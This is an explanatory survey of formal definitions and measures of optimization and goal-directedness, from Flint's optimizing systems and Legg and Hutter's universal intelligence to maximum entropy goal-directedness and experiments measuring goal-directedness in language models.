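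*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on machine-learning systems that become optimizers themselves, restricts the word "optimizer" to systems that search internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This definition excludes the bottle cap, as intended, but Demski objects that it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings without any apparent search. It would also exclude many thermostat-like systems. He suggests that someone might devise a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and feedback systems a high one.

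A chess program is a controller, because each move in a real game counts and it can't take any back, but it chooses its moves by selection. A controller that searches using a model of its surroundings may be excellent at selection, finding the best plan according to the model, and still control badly because the model is wrong. Demski does not regard the distinction as precise. He considers defining selection as optimization in which only the end result matters, and control as optimization in which every step does, but natural selection doesn't fit the first definition, since real animals live and die at each step. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

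### Performance across many environments

Kosoy mainly criticized Flint for leaving out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball can only roll down the valley it is in. She also warned that treating everything that optimizes as one kind of danger would group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI, although these dangers need very different remedies.

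Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence by this breadth. After comparing many definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then needed a way to tell the agent its goal. Building the goal in would restrict each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude animals that don't understand language, such as dogs and cats. So in their mathematical framework, the environment instead sends the agent a reward with each observation.

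The formula, in the form used by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where π is the agent's policy and the sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As before, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total.

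Suppose there are only two environments. The simple one has a 2-bit program and a weight of 1/4, and the complex one has a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. Policy A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while Policy B earns 0.5 and 1.

Υ(A) = 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.23

Υ(B) = 0.5/4 + 1/32 ≈ 0.16

A is the more intelligent policy by this measure. The policy that maximises Υ is *AIXI*, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning each computable environment a probability in proportion to its weight, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. The measure is computable only in the limit, and Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build.

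The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. On a machine where the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 2, A scores about 0.05 and B about 0.27, so B now counts as more intelligent. The choice of machine hardly matters for data compression and prediction, because it changes the relevant bounds only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

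The proof uses a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π, let H be an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. A suitable reference machine makes H so simple that AIXI gives it a probability of 1/(1 + ε), for some small ε. As long as the agent follows π, H and the normal mixture of environments produce the same observations, so no evidence lowers this probability. Leaving π can earn reward only if H is false, so the expected reward for leaving is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives H a probability of about 99 per cent, and the expected reward for leaving π is less than 0.01. If the expected reward for following π is even 0.02, AIXI will follow it.

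This cannot happen to a pure predictor, because it sees what comes next regardless of its prediction, whereas an agent never learns what would have followed from the actions it avoided. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective, because with a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score close to the minimum.

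An additional drive to explore would reduce the problem for AIXI, but the measure would still depend on the machine. One could allow only "natural" machines, such as those that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but one would then have to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. A more basic objection is to the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as its justification. An environment can have a short program even if no real agent is likely to encounter it.

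Υ is also limited as a measure of goal-directedness because the goal is always reward. A policy that skilfully avoided reward in every environment would score close to zero, even though it would steer outcomes as reliably as AIXI does.

Kosoy has proposed a measure that works for any utility function U. It compares a policy π with policies drawn at random:

g(π | U) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well as π)

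"Does as well" refers to expected utility, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. This is Yudkowsky's measure with policies in place of outcomes, and Yudkowsky had already suggested scoring plans by how improbably high their expected utility is. If we draw the one-step mouse's four deterministic policies with equal probability, approaching the cheese scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Three of the four policies do at least as well as always going left, so that policy scores 0.42 bits, and avoiding the cheese scores 0. A mouse that had to respond correctly to ten smells, with two possible actions for each, would have 1,024 policies, and the only perfect one would score 10 bits.

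The score depends on how the policies are drawn. If half of them approached the cheese, the mouse that does so would score only 1 bit. The measure also doesn't remove the triviality problem by itself, because a policy of always going left scores the full 2 bits on a utility function designed to fit it. Identifying a policy's goal also requires penalizing complicated utility functions, as Kosoy does.

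### Bottle caps, heat and death

Some definitions of optimization compare an outcome with what would have happened without the system. These definitions count the bottle cap as an optimizer, and in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that they also exclude some real optimizers. He adapts a type of case from philosophical debates about moral responsibility, in which someone chooses to do something that a hidden backup would otherwise have made them do. For example, if a thermostat has a spare that takes over when it fails, removing the first thermostat would make no difference to the room, even though that thermostat controls the heating.

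Flint avoids the comparison with an absent system. He says that the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system because its target set, with all the water inside, is the same as its basin. If a molecule gets outside, nothing brings it back. This choice of basin isn't arbitrary if the basin has to be the largest set of configurations that lead to the target, because an ordinary cap keeps water elsewhere in the room from getting into the bottle. If the cap let molecules in but not out, water in a sealed room would gradually collect in the bottle, and the room would be an optimizing system by Flint's definition.

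The requirement that the target set be small is harder to apply. Gas in a closed box spreads out until its entropy is as high as possible, and the universe also appears to be moving towards maximum entropy. Flint argues that almost every possible configuration of the universe already has close to the maximum entropy, so the target set contains nearly all of the basin. The universe is therefore not an optimizing system, or only an extremely weak one. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same result, since a share close to 1 corresponds to almost 0 bits.

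The ball's target is small only if we count the ball's position and ignore the heat produced by friction. By Liouville's theorem, a result of classical mechanics, any set of exact microscopic states of an isolated system evolves into a set of the same volume. When the ball comes to rest, friction has turned its energy into heat, and the differences between its possible starting points remain in the motion of molecules.

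Yudkowsky accepts this and puts it in terms of preferences. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and you don't know which way it is set. Forcing it into the safe position moves one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. You care about the switch and not about the photon, so by your preferences things have become more orderly. If people cared equally about every variable in the universe, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible. This seems right, but it implies that we cannot tell from the physics alone whether a target is small. Flint wanted to analyse complete physical systems, but someone still has to choose which of their variables count.

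Death raises a similar question, because living things also reach it from almost any state and don't leave it. Flint says an optimizing system dies when something pushes it out of its basin, but one could equally call death the target. The usual answer is that death is not a small target, because there are far more ways to arrange atoms into a dead tree, or into soil and gas, than into a living tree.

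The tree eventually dies, so its growth towards full size is temporary. An *ergodic* system is, roughly, one whose path eventually spreads over all the states available to it. *Defining optimization* notes that optimization is in a sense impossible in such a system, and that the laws of physics often produce such systems, yet we regularly see things that look like optimization. Optimization may therefore be a temporary feature of part of a system's path. Flint suggests amending the definition either by assuming an outside source of power or by requiring only that the system approach its target up to some time T. He doesn't think the problem is serious, since people describe thermostats without mentioning the heat death of the universe.

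### Optimizing systems in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to define Flint's terms precisely in Conway's Game of Life, a world much simpler than ours. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules don't separate an agent from its environment, so the game is useful for studying agents that are part of the world they act on.

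The study matches Flint's examples with well-known patterns. A *block*, a square of four live cells that never changes, corresponds to the bottle cap. A *glider*, which travels diagonally across the grid, corresponds to the satellite because it doesn't return to its old path if a collision redirects it. An *eater* corresponds to the ball in the valley because it destroys gliders that run into it and then recovers its shape. The study's counterpart to the ball with a robot is a hypothetical mobile eater that searches for things to destroy.

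To define robustness, let p be a pattern and let c be a *context*, meaning the rest of the board. Write c(p) for the board with p placed in c. Let P be a set of target boards and C a set of contexts. Then:

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board c(p) eventually reaches a state in P.

For example, let P contain only the board with the eater alone on it, and let C contain boards on which gliders are heading for the eater. The eater is robust for P within C. The basin of attraction is the largest C within which the eater is robust for P. Perturbations don't need separate treatment, since a glider that will hit the eater after 100 steps is already part of the context.

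A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of possible goals if, in some set of contexts, a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any one of those goals. Rotating a glider gun, which produces a stream of gliders, lets it fire into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer makes it compute something else. The study suggests that retargetability may conflict with robustness, because an input that can be changed deliberately can also be changed by accident, and a glider that hits the input will leave the computer working towards something else. An accidental change to the memory of Flint's robot could redirect it in the same way.

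The definitions are still incomplete because they depend on a large C, a small P and a small change, with no settled way to measure size. The researchers considered counting the boards in a set, counting live cells, or using the length of the shortest description, but found none of these clearly correct. Another problem emerged after publication. The researchers had first treated the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray cells on it soon die out. But stray cells also die out when there is a block elsewhere on the board, so by this test every finite pattern is an optimizing system. They called this result "not very interesting". One reader was willing to accept it, arguing that if two distant planets are falling towards each other, the universe is robustly heading for a collision whatever people do on Earth. The reader proposed treating parts that don't affect each other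 as separate optimizing systems.

### The search for an agreed definition

Dovetail, a research group led by Alex Altair, treats defining optimization as one of its main problems. Its page *Defining optimization* states that no formal definition is currently accepted, and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. The group's own usage, given in *Optimization*, is close to Yudkowsky's. An optimizing system is one that moves up a given ordering of states, and if the states have a probability measure, one can express the climb in bits. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A ball that takes two seconds to gain 4 bits has a power of 2 bits per second, whereas an exhaustive search that takes a century has hardly any. The group uses "optimizer" only when one can attribute the optimization to a particular region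 of the system, which is similar to Flint's duality.

Dovetail counts systems with simple attractors as optimizing systems. Excluding them for being too simple or too unsurprising seems hard to do without bringing in the observer's knowledge. But if they are included, we learn little about a system by calling it an optimizing system, and the interesting differences are all of degree. Measuring those differences requires choosing which outcomes to count and which disturbances to consider.

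In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks whether one could tell from a single state of a system whether it will lead to optimization later, and he hopes that theorems will eventually help answer this. He also suspects that a process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds has to work out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly, as an agent does. He lists proving this as an open problem.

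## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

Definitions of optimizing systems are meant to avoid relying on an observer, but someone still has to choose which outcomes and disturbances count. Dennett starts with an observer who wants to predict what a thing will do, and distinguishes several strategies, or *stances*, for doing so. In the *physical stance*, people predict from the thing's composition and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences". In the *design stance*, they rely on what its designer built it to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the *intentional stance*, they assume that it has beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

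Dennett claims that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with examples adapted from his. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. Ascribing a goal is more useful for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is purely reactive, picking a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. However, to predict a move from the short description, the observer has to work out which moves are good.

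### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, starts with an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

If the method assumes optimal behaviour, a single mistake rules out a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten could not want cheese, because an optimal cheese-seeker would never miss. Later versions therefore include a model of errors. Suppose a mouse that wants cheese errs one time in five. The probability of a particular sequence of eight hits and two misses is then 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067. For a mouse that moves at random, it is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, so the sequence is about seven times as likely if the mouse wants cheese.

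An observer with a wrong model of an agent's errors can infer the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues list conditions under which experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

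Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the observed system has a goal, so it will return a reward function for a stone as well as for a mouse.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues wanted to calculate whether a system is better described as having a goal in the first place. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the same behaviour. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* usually takes the action that best serves some goal. Since the observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal is right, each side is a *mixture*, which averages the predictions of all its members, weighted by their prior probabilities w:

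M_device = Σ w(d) × P(actions | observations, device d)

M_agent = Σ w(u) × P(actions | observations, agent with goal u)

If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small maze of squares, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. The maze contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon, and reaching each one is a possible goal with a prior of 1/4. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the mixture averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device responds only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. There are therefore 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴,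 deterministic rules. Devices can also make errors.

The formulas are simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along a corridor, with the magenta balloon still some way ahead and the other three behind it. Only one move is best for the magenta goal at each step. Averaging over ε gives ten best moves in a row a probability of 1/11, and multiplying by the goal's prior gives 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing. The device mixture begins by giving each of the four moves an equal chance, and its confidence in "keep going right" grows with each step:

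1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87. Suppose the corridor has a corner, so that the triangle goes five steps right, meets a wall and goes five steps up. The goal still explains every move, so the probability of the moves if the triangle is an agent stays at 1/44. The device mixture has to learn separately what the triangle does at a wall and after moving up, so the probability it assigns to the moves falls to 1/7,840. The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore rises above 0.99.

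The table shows results for the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
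| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes goal partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is so hard to reach. When the triangle changes goal partway, classifying it as an agent requires a mixture that lets agents switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If agents had to keep one goal throughout, their score would be 92.14, and the triangle would count as a device.

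The calculation compares only devices and agents, with no option for "neither". On the random path, guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The probability of 0.92 therefore means only that the device mixture predicted the path slightly less badly than the agent mixture.

The result for the wall-follower depends on which goals the calculation includes. Orseau and colleagues grant that it may be tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but think this loses its appeal once one sees how simple the rule is. The calculation didn't test that goal, because it wasn't one of the four included. It might have predicted badly anyway, because most moves in open space avoid walls equally well, so the goal would rarely indicate which one the triangle makes.

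### Priors and the thermostat

In a more general version, the mixtures contain all computable devices and goals, and a description that takes ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If one goal and one device rule both predict the behaviour perfectly, and we ignore all the others, then

P(agent) = 1 / (1 + 2^(ℓ_goal − ℓ_device))

A thermostat's behaviour fits both the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". These descriptions are about equally long, so the probability of the goal description is about ½. That probability falls to 1/3 if the goal is one bit longer than the rule in the observer's language, and rises to 2/3 if the goal is one bit shorter. This makes the thermostat a borderline case. Dennett describes it as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

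With this prior, a device can also imitate any agent. Its program can include a planner that works out the best action for a given goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most as many extra bits as the planner's length. This limits how strongly the evidence can favour agency, however long we watch.

Orseau and colleagues consider a *speed prior*, which also penalises computation time, so a device that contains a planner is penalised for the time it spends planning. Agent descriptions receive no such penalty, so almost anything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving goals a smaller weight, for example 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), but the formula does not determine how large this correction should be. They accept that the final probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge, which is consistent with Dennett's view.

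### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they compare predictions from a goal with random guessing rather than with predictions from a device. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better the goal predicts a system's decisions.

The calculation begins with a *causal model*, which represents what affects what. In the one-step mouse world, the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The next step is to propose that the move is a decision and that the mouse's utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

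Next, we need to know what behaviour this goal predicts. Assuming perfect behaviour would exclude clumsy mice, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility that a mouse could achieve, from −1 to 1. For each value they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that achieves it, since anything less random would add an assumption that the goal does not justify. For a single decision, these policies have the form

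π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | a′, s])

where s is what the system observes, a is an action and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. In a longer task, each action's value also includes the rewards that the same imperfect policy can expect later.

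Finally, we choose the β that best predicts the actual behaviour and subtract the score of random guessing. With m available actions at each decision,

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/m)) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the result is in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits.

For the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, the model mouse approaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β)). This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of the real mouse's moves is then

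0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. Other values of β predict the mouse less well; the gain over guessing is 0.18 with β = 0.5 and 0.17 with β = 1. If a mouse always approaches the cheese, an infinite β predicts this with certainty, and MEG is 0.69. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so the best β and MEG are both 0.

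In a Markov decision process, a program can find β by raising it when the real system scores higher than the model and lowering it when the system scores lower. For the clumsy mouse, the program stops when the model also scores 0.6.

### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

MEG meets the formal requirements listed earlier. Shifting or rescaling the utility, even by a negative number, leaves MEG unchanged because β adjusts to compensate. For example, doubling the utility halves the best β. Some earlier methods effectively fix β at 1. With β fixed, the mouse that always gets the cheese has an average log probability of −0.13 for the original utility and −0.018 for twice that utility, so it would appear to pursue the doubled utility more strongly, although the preferences are the same.

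MEG lies between 0 and ln m summed over all the decisions. It cannot be negative because β = 0 is always available and predicts as well as guessing, and it cannot exceed the upper bound because no prediction is better than certainty. A random policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy reaches the maximum.

MEG is zero for a utility that the system cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform, and it predicts the system's behaviour no better than random guessing.

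If the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a class of candidates. When utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, invariance leaves three candidates to check: getting the cheese is better than not getting it, worse, or no different.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. If a system's decisions affect some later variables T only through earlier variables S, then the system's MEG for S, under the best utility function of S, is at least as high as its MEG for T. This is because a utility function of S can give each outcome of S the average utility of the T outcomes that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under either function, so both functions give the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow,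 so an observer need not wait a week for evidence. This conclusion requires that the variables for tomorrow include everything through which the agent affects next week.

### Measuring policies near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. The researchers measured MEG for this reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

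In one experiment, the policy acted at random with probability ε and optimally otherwise. In another, the policies were optimal, but the goal region was between one and four squares long.

| Policy | MEG, actual reward | MEG, best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
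| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More randomness lowers both scores, as it should. A longer goal region generally lowers the score for the actual reward, although the score rises slightly at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying. The score in the right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. The best-predicting utility function therefore need not be the one the policy was optimal for, and an observer using MEG to identify the agent's goal would infer one narrower than its actual reward.

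The neural network should be able to represent the actual reward, so with one goal square the right-hand score should be at least 37.8, but it is 34.3. Because the search for the best network may stop early, MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

An optimal policy for one goal square scores 37.8, while one that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. This is probably because MEG's model assigns much lower probability to serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, than to minor ones, whereas the policies in the experiment made both equally often. Orseau and colleagues' agents also make serious and minor mistakes indiscriminately, so the two methods could give different results for the same error-prone system.

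### Objections to MEG

MEG does not change when the utility is multiplied by −1, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They also offer a signed version of MEG, which is negative for a policy that does worse than chance.

The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions and available actions. Over ten separate trials, the clumsy mouse scores about 1.9 nats, more than the perfect mouse scores in one. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as an amount of evidence, since ten trials provide more evidence than one. To compare how goal-directed the mice are, one would have to divide each score by its maximum, which gives 0.28 for the clumsy mouse and 1 for the perfect one, whatever the number of trials.

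MEG deals with the triviality problem by excluding the system's own actions from the variables its utility may depend on. If utility could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy would reach the maximum MEG. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. But MEG may be close to zero if the chosen variables leave out what the system pursues, so a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals rather than a lack of goals.

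Because MEG compares predictions with chance, it also makes the thermostat a much clearer case of goal-directedness than Orseau and colleagues found it. A thermostat that has two actions and always takes the better one for keeping the room near its setting has the highest possible MEG, even though a one-line rule predicts it just as well. MEG therefore only partly meets the demand that a goal should explain behaviour better than an account of the mechanism does, because it doesn't compare the two.

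MEG also depends on the situations in which an experimenter observes the system. Suppose the cheese always lies on the lit side of the box. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks light then behave identically, and both score 0.69 for both goals. The experimenter can tell them apart by moving the lamp, but cannot predict from the original scores what each will do. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if a difference in the first step makes them spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, which would bring it closer to the theory of Kenton and colleagues, covered in the next section.

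### Policies that suit many reward functions

Like Kosoy's measure, the general version of Orseau and colleagues' method is impractical to compute. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera propose an alternative that avoids searching for the best goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One draws a policy at random, and the other draws a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

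G(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimise) / P(π | random policy)

In a world with two rooms, an agent can stay or move at each step. There are four deterministic policies, so drawing a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If each room has a random reward, the optimal policy is to go to the better room and stay there. "End up in room A" and "end up in room B" are each optimal half the time, so each has G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. Always staying is never optimal, because an agent that starts in the worse room would remain there. Always moving is never optimal either, so both policies have G = 0.

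Larger worlds have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a *classifier*, a program that predicts which procedure produced a given policy. If the procedures are equally likely and the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from optimising a reward, then G = p/(1 − p). Each policy that settles in one room has p = 2/3, so G is again 2.

They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions, in which every state had an action that led back to the same state. The best clue to whether a policy came from optimising a reward was whether it ever stayed in one state forever. Policies that did so less often, and that passed through states with more exits, were more likely to have come from optimisation. The method relies on worlds with this kind of structure. When actions had random results, optimal policies were spread so evenly over all possible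 policies that they were hard to distinguish from random ones.

Another version of the definition uses *sparse* reward functions, which give significant reward in only a few places. Xu and Rivera regard these as simpler goals that require more foresight. Their classifiers for the small worlds could not reliably distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for ordinary ones. A classifier learned the distinction in a larger simulated taxi world, but tests of whether it was detecting goal-directedness were inconclusive.

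They then tried a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, correcting either every token (a word or part of a word) or only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier given the models' internal activity learned to distinguish these kinds of training, and it ranked them correctly for models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse correction leaves a detectable trace, but not that the sparsely corrected models had goals to a greater degree, since the experiment didn't test their behaviour for that.

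### Measurements of language models

A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not be trying very hard. MEG gives 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. Tom Everitt also worked on MEG, but here he and his colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

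GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

If the mouse's nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, the mouse can score at most 0.6 on average. It does score 0.6, so its GD is 1. If its nose is perfect, the mouse could score 1, so a score of 0.6 gives it a GD of 0.6.

To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues needed to know what each model could do. They gave the models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that test to simulate which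 blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully when building the tower.

The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disruptions and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. In March and April 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task and each part 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because their output often included made-up responses from the environment.

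Most models did not fully use their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a worse pair of towers than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Their goal-directedness was very high when they built the two towers despite disruptions, although no model did that task perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could carry out building instructions almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness was lower.

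The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that GD measures a stable property of a model. A test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks kept falling, gave a similar order except for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement a large part of the gap remained.

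The gap is not explained just by models losing track in long tasks. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long conversation, the models usually did better than on the full task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The method assumes that a model uses its full capabilities on the small tests. If it doesn't, the estimate of its capabilities is too low and its GD is too high. GD also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained these models to be brief, so a model that measures only once might have a low GD because it is pursuing brevity.

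Arghal and colleagues compared the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with its internal activity. The model received a text map of a maze and chose one step at a time. The mazes were between 7 and 15 squares wide, and ranged from open floors to dense networks of walls. The model's moves were less often optimal in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model's performance did not just reflect a bias towards certain layouts.

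They then added a key and a door. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key present and 76 per cent without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. The detours could come from a weak second goal of collecting keys or from a mistaken belief that the key would be useful, and the moves alone do not show which.

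Arghal and colleagues therefore trained separate programs to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the positions it represented for itself and the goal. The result was a rough map that kept both positions approximately right. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that looked like failures to pursue the goal may have been reasonable given an inaccurate picture of the maze. After the model reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the layout and later moves than before, and was more narrowly about the next step.

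## Agents as systems that adapt to the consequences of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that rolls into a pipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it does not fit, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

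Measures such as MEG, which also uses causal graphs, score a system's actual behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' method does too, and Kenton and colleagues argue that it could therefore mistake the rock for an agent. They add that the method has little information to use when a system makes only one choice between two options, since every possible behaviour already has a very short description. Their own test requires experiments that change the consequences of the system's actions.

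### Links between mechanisms

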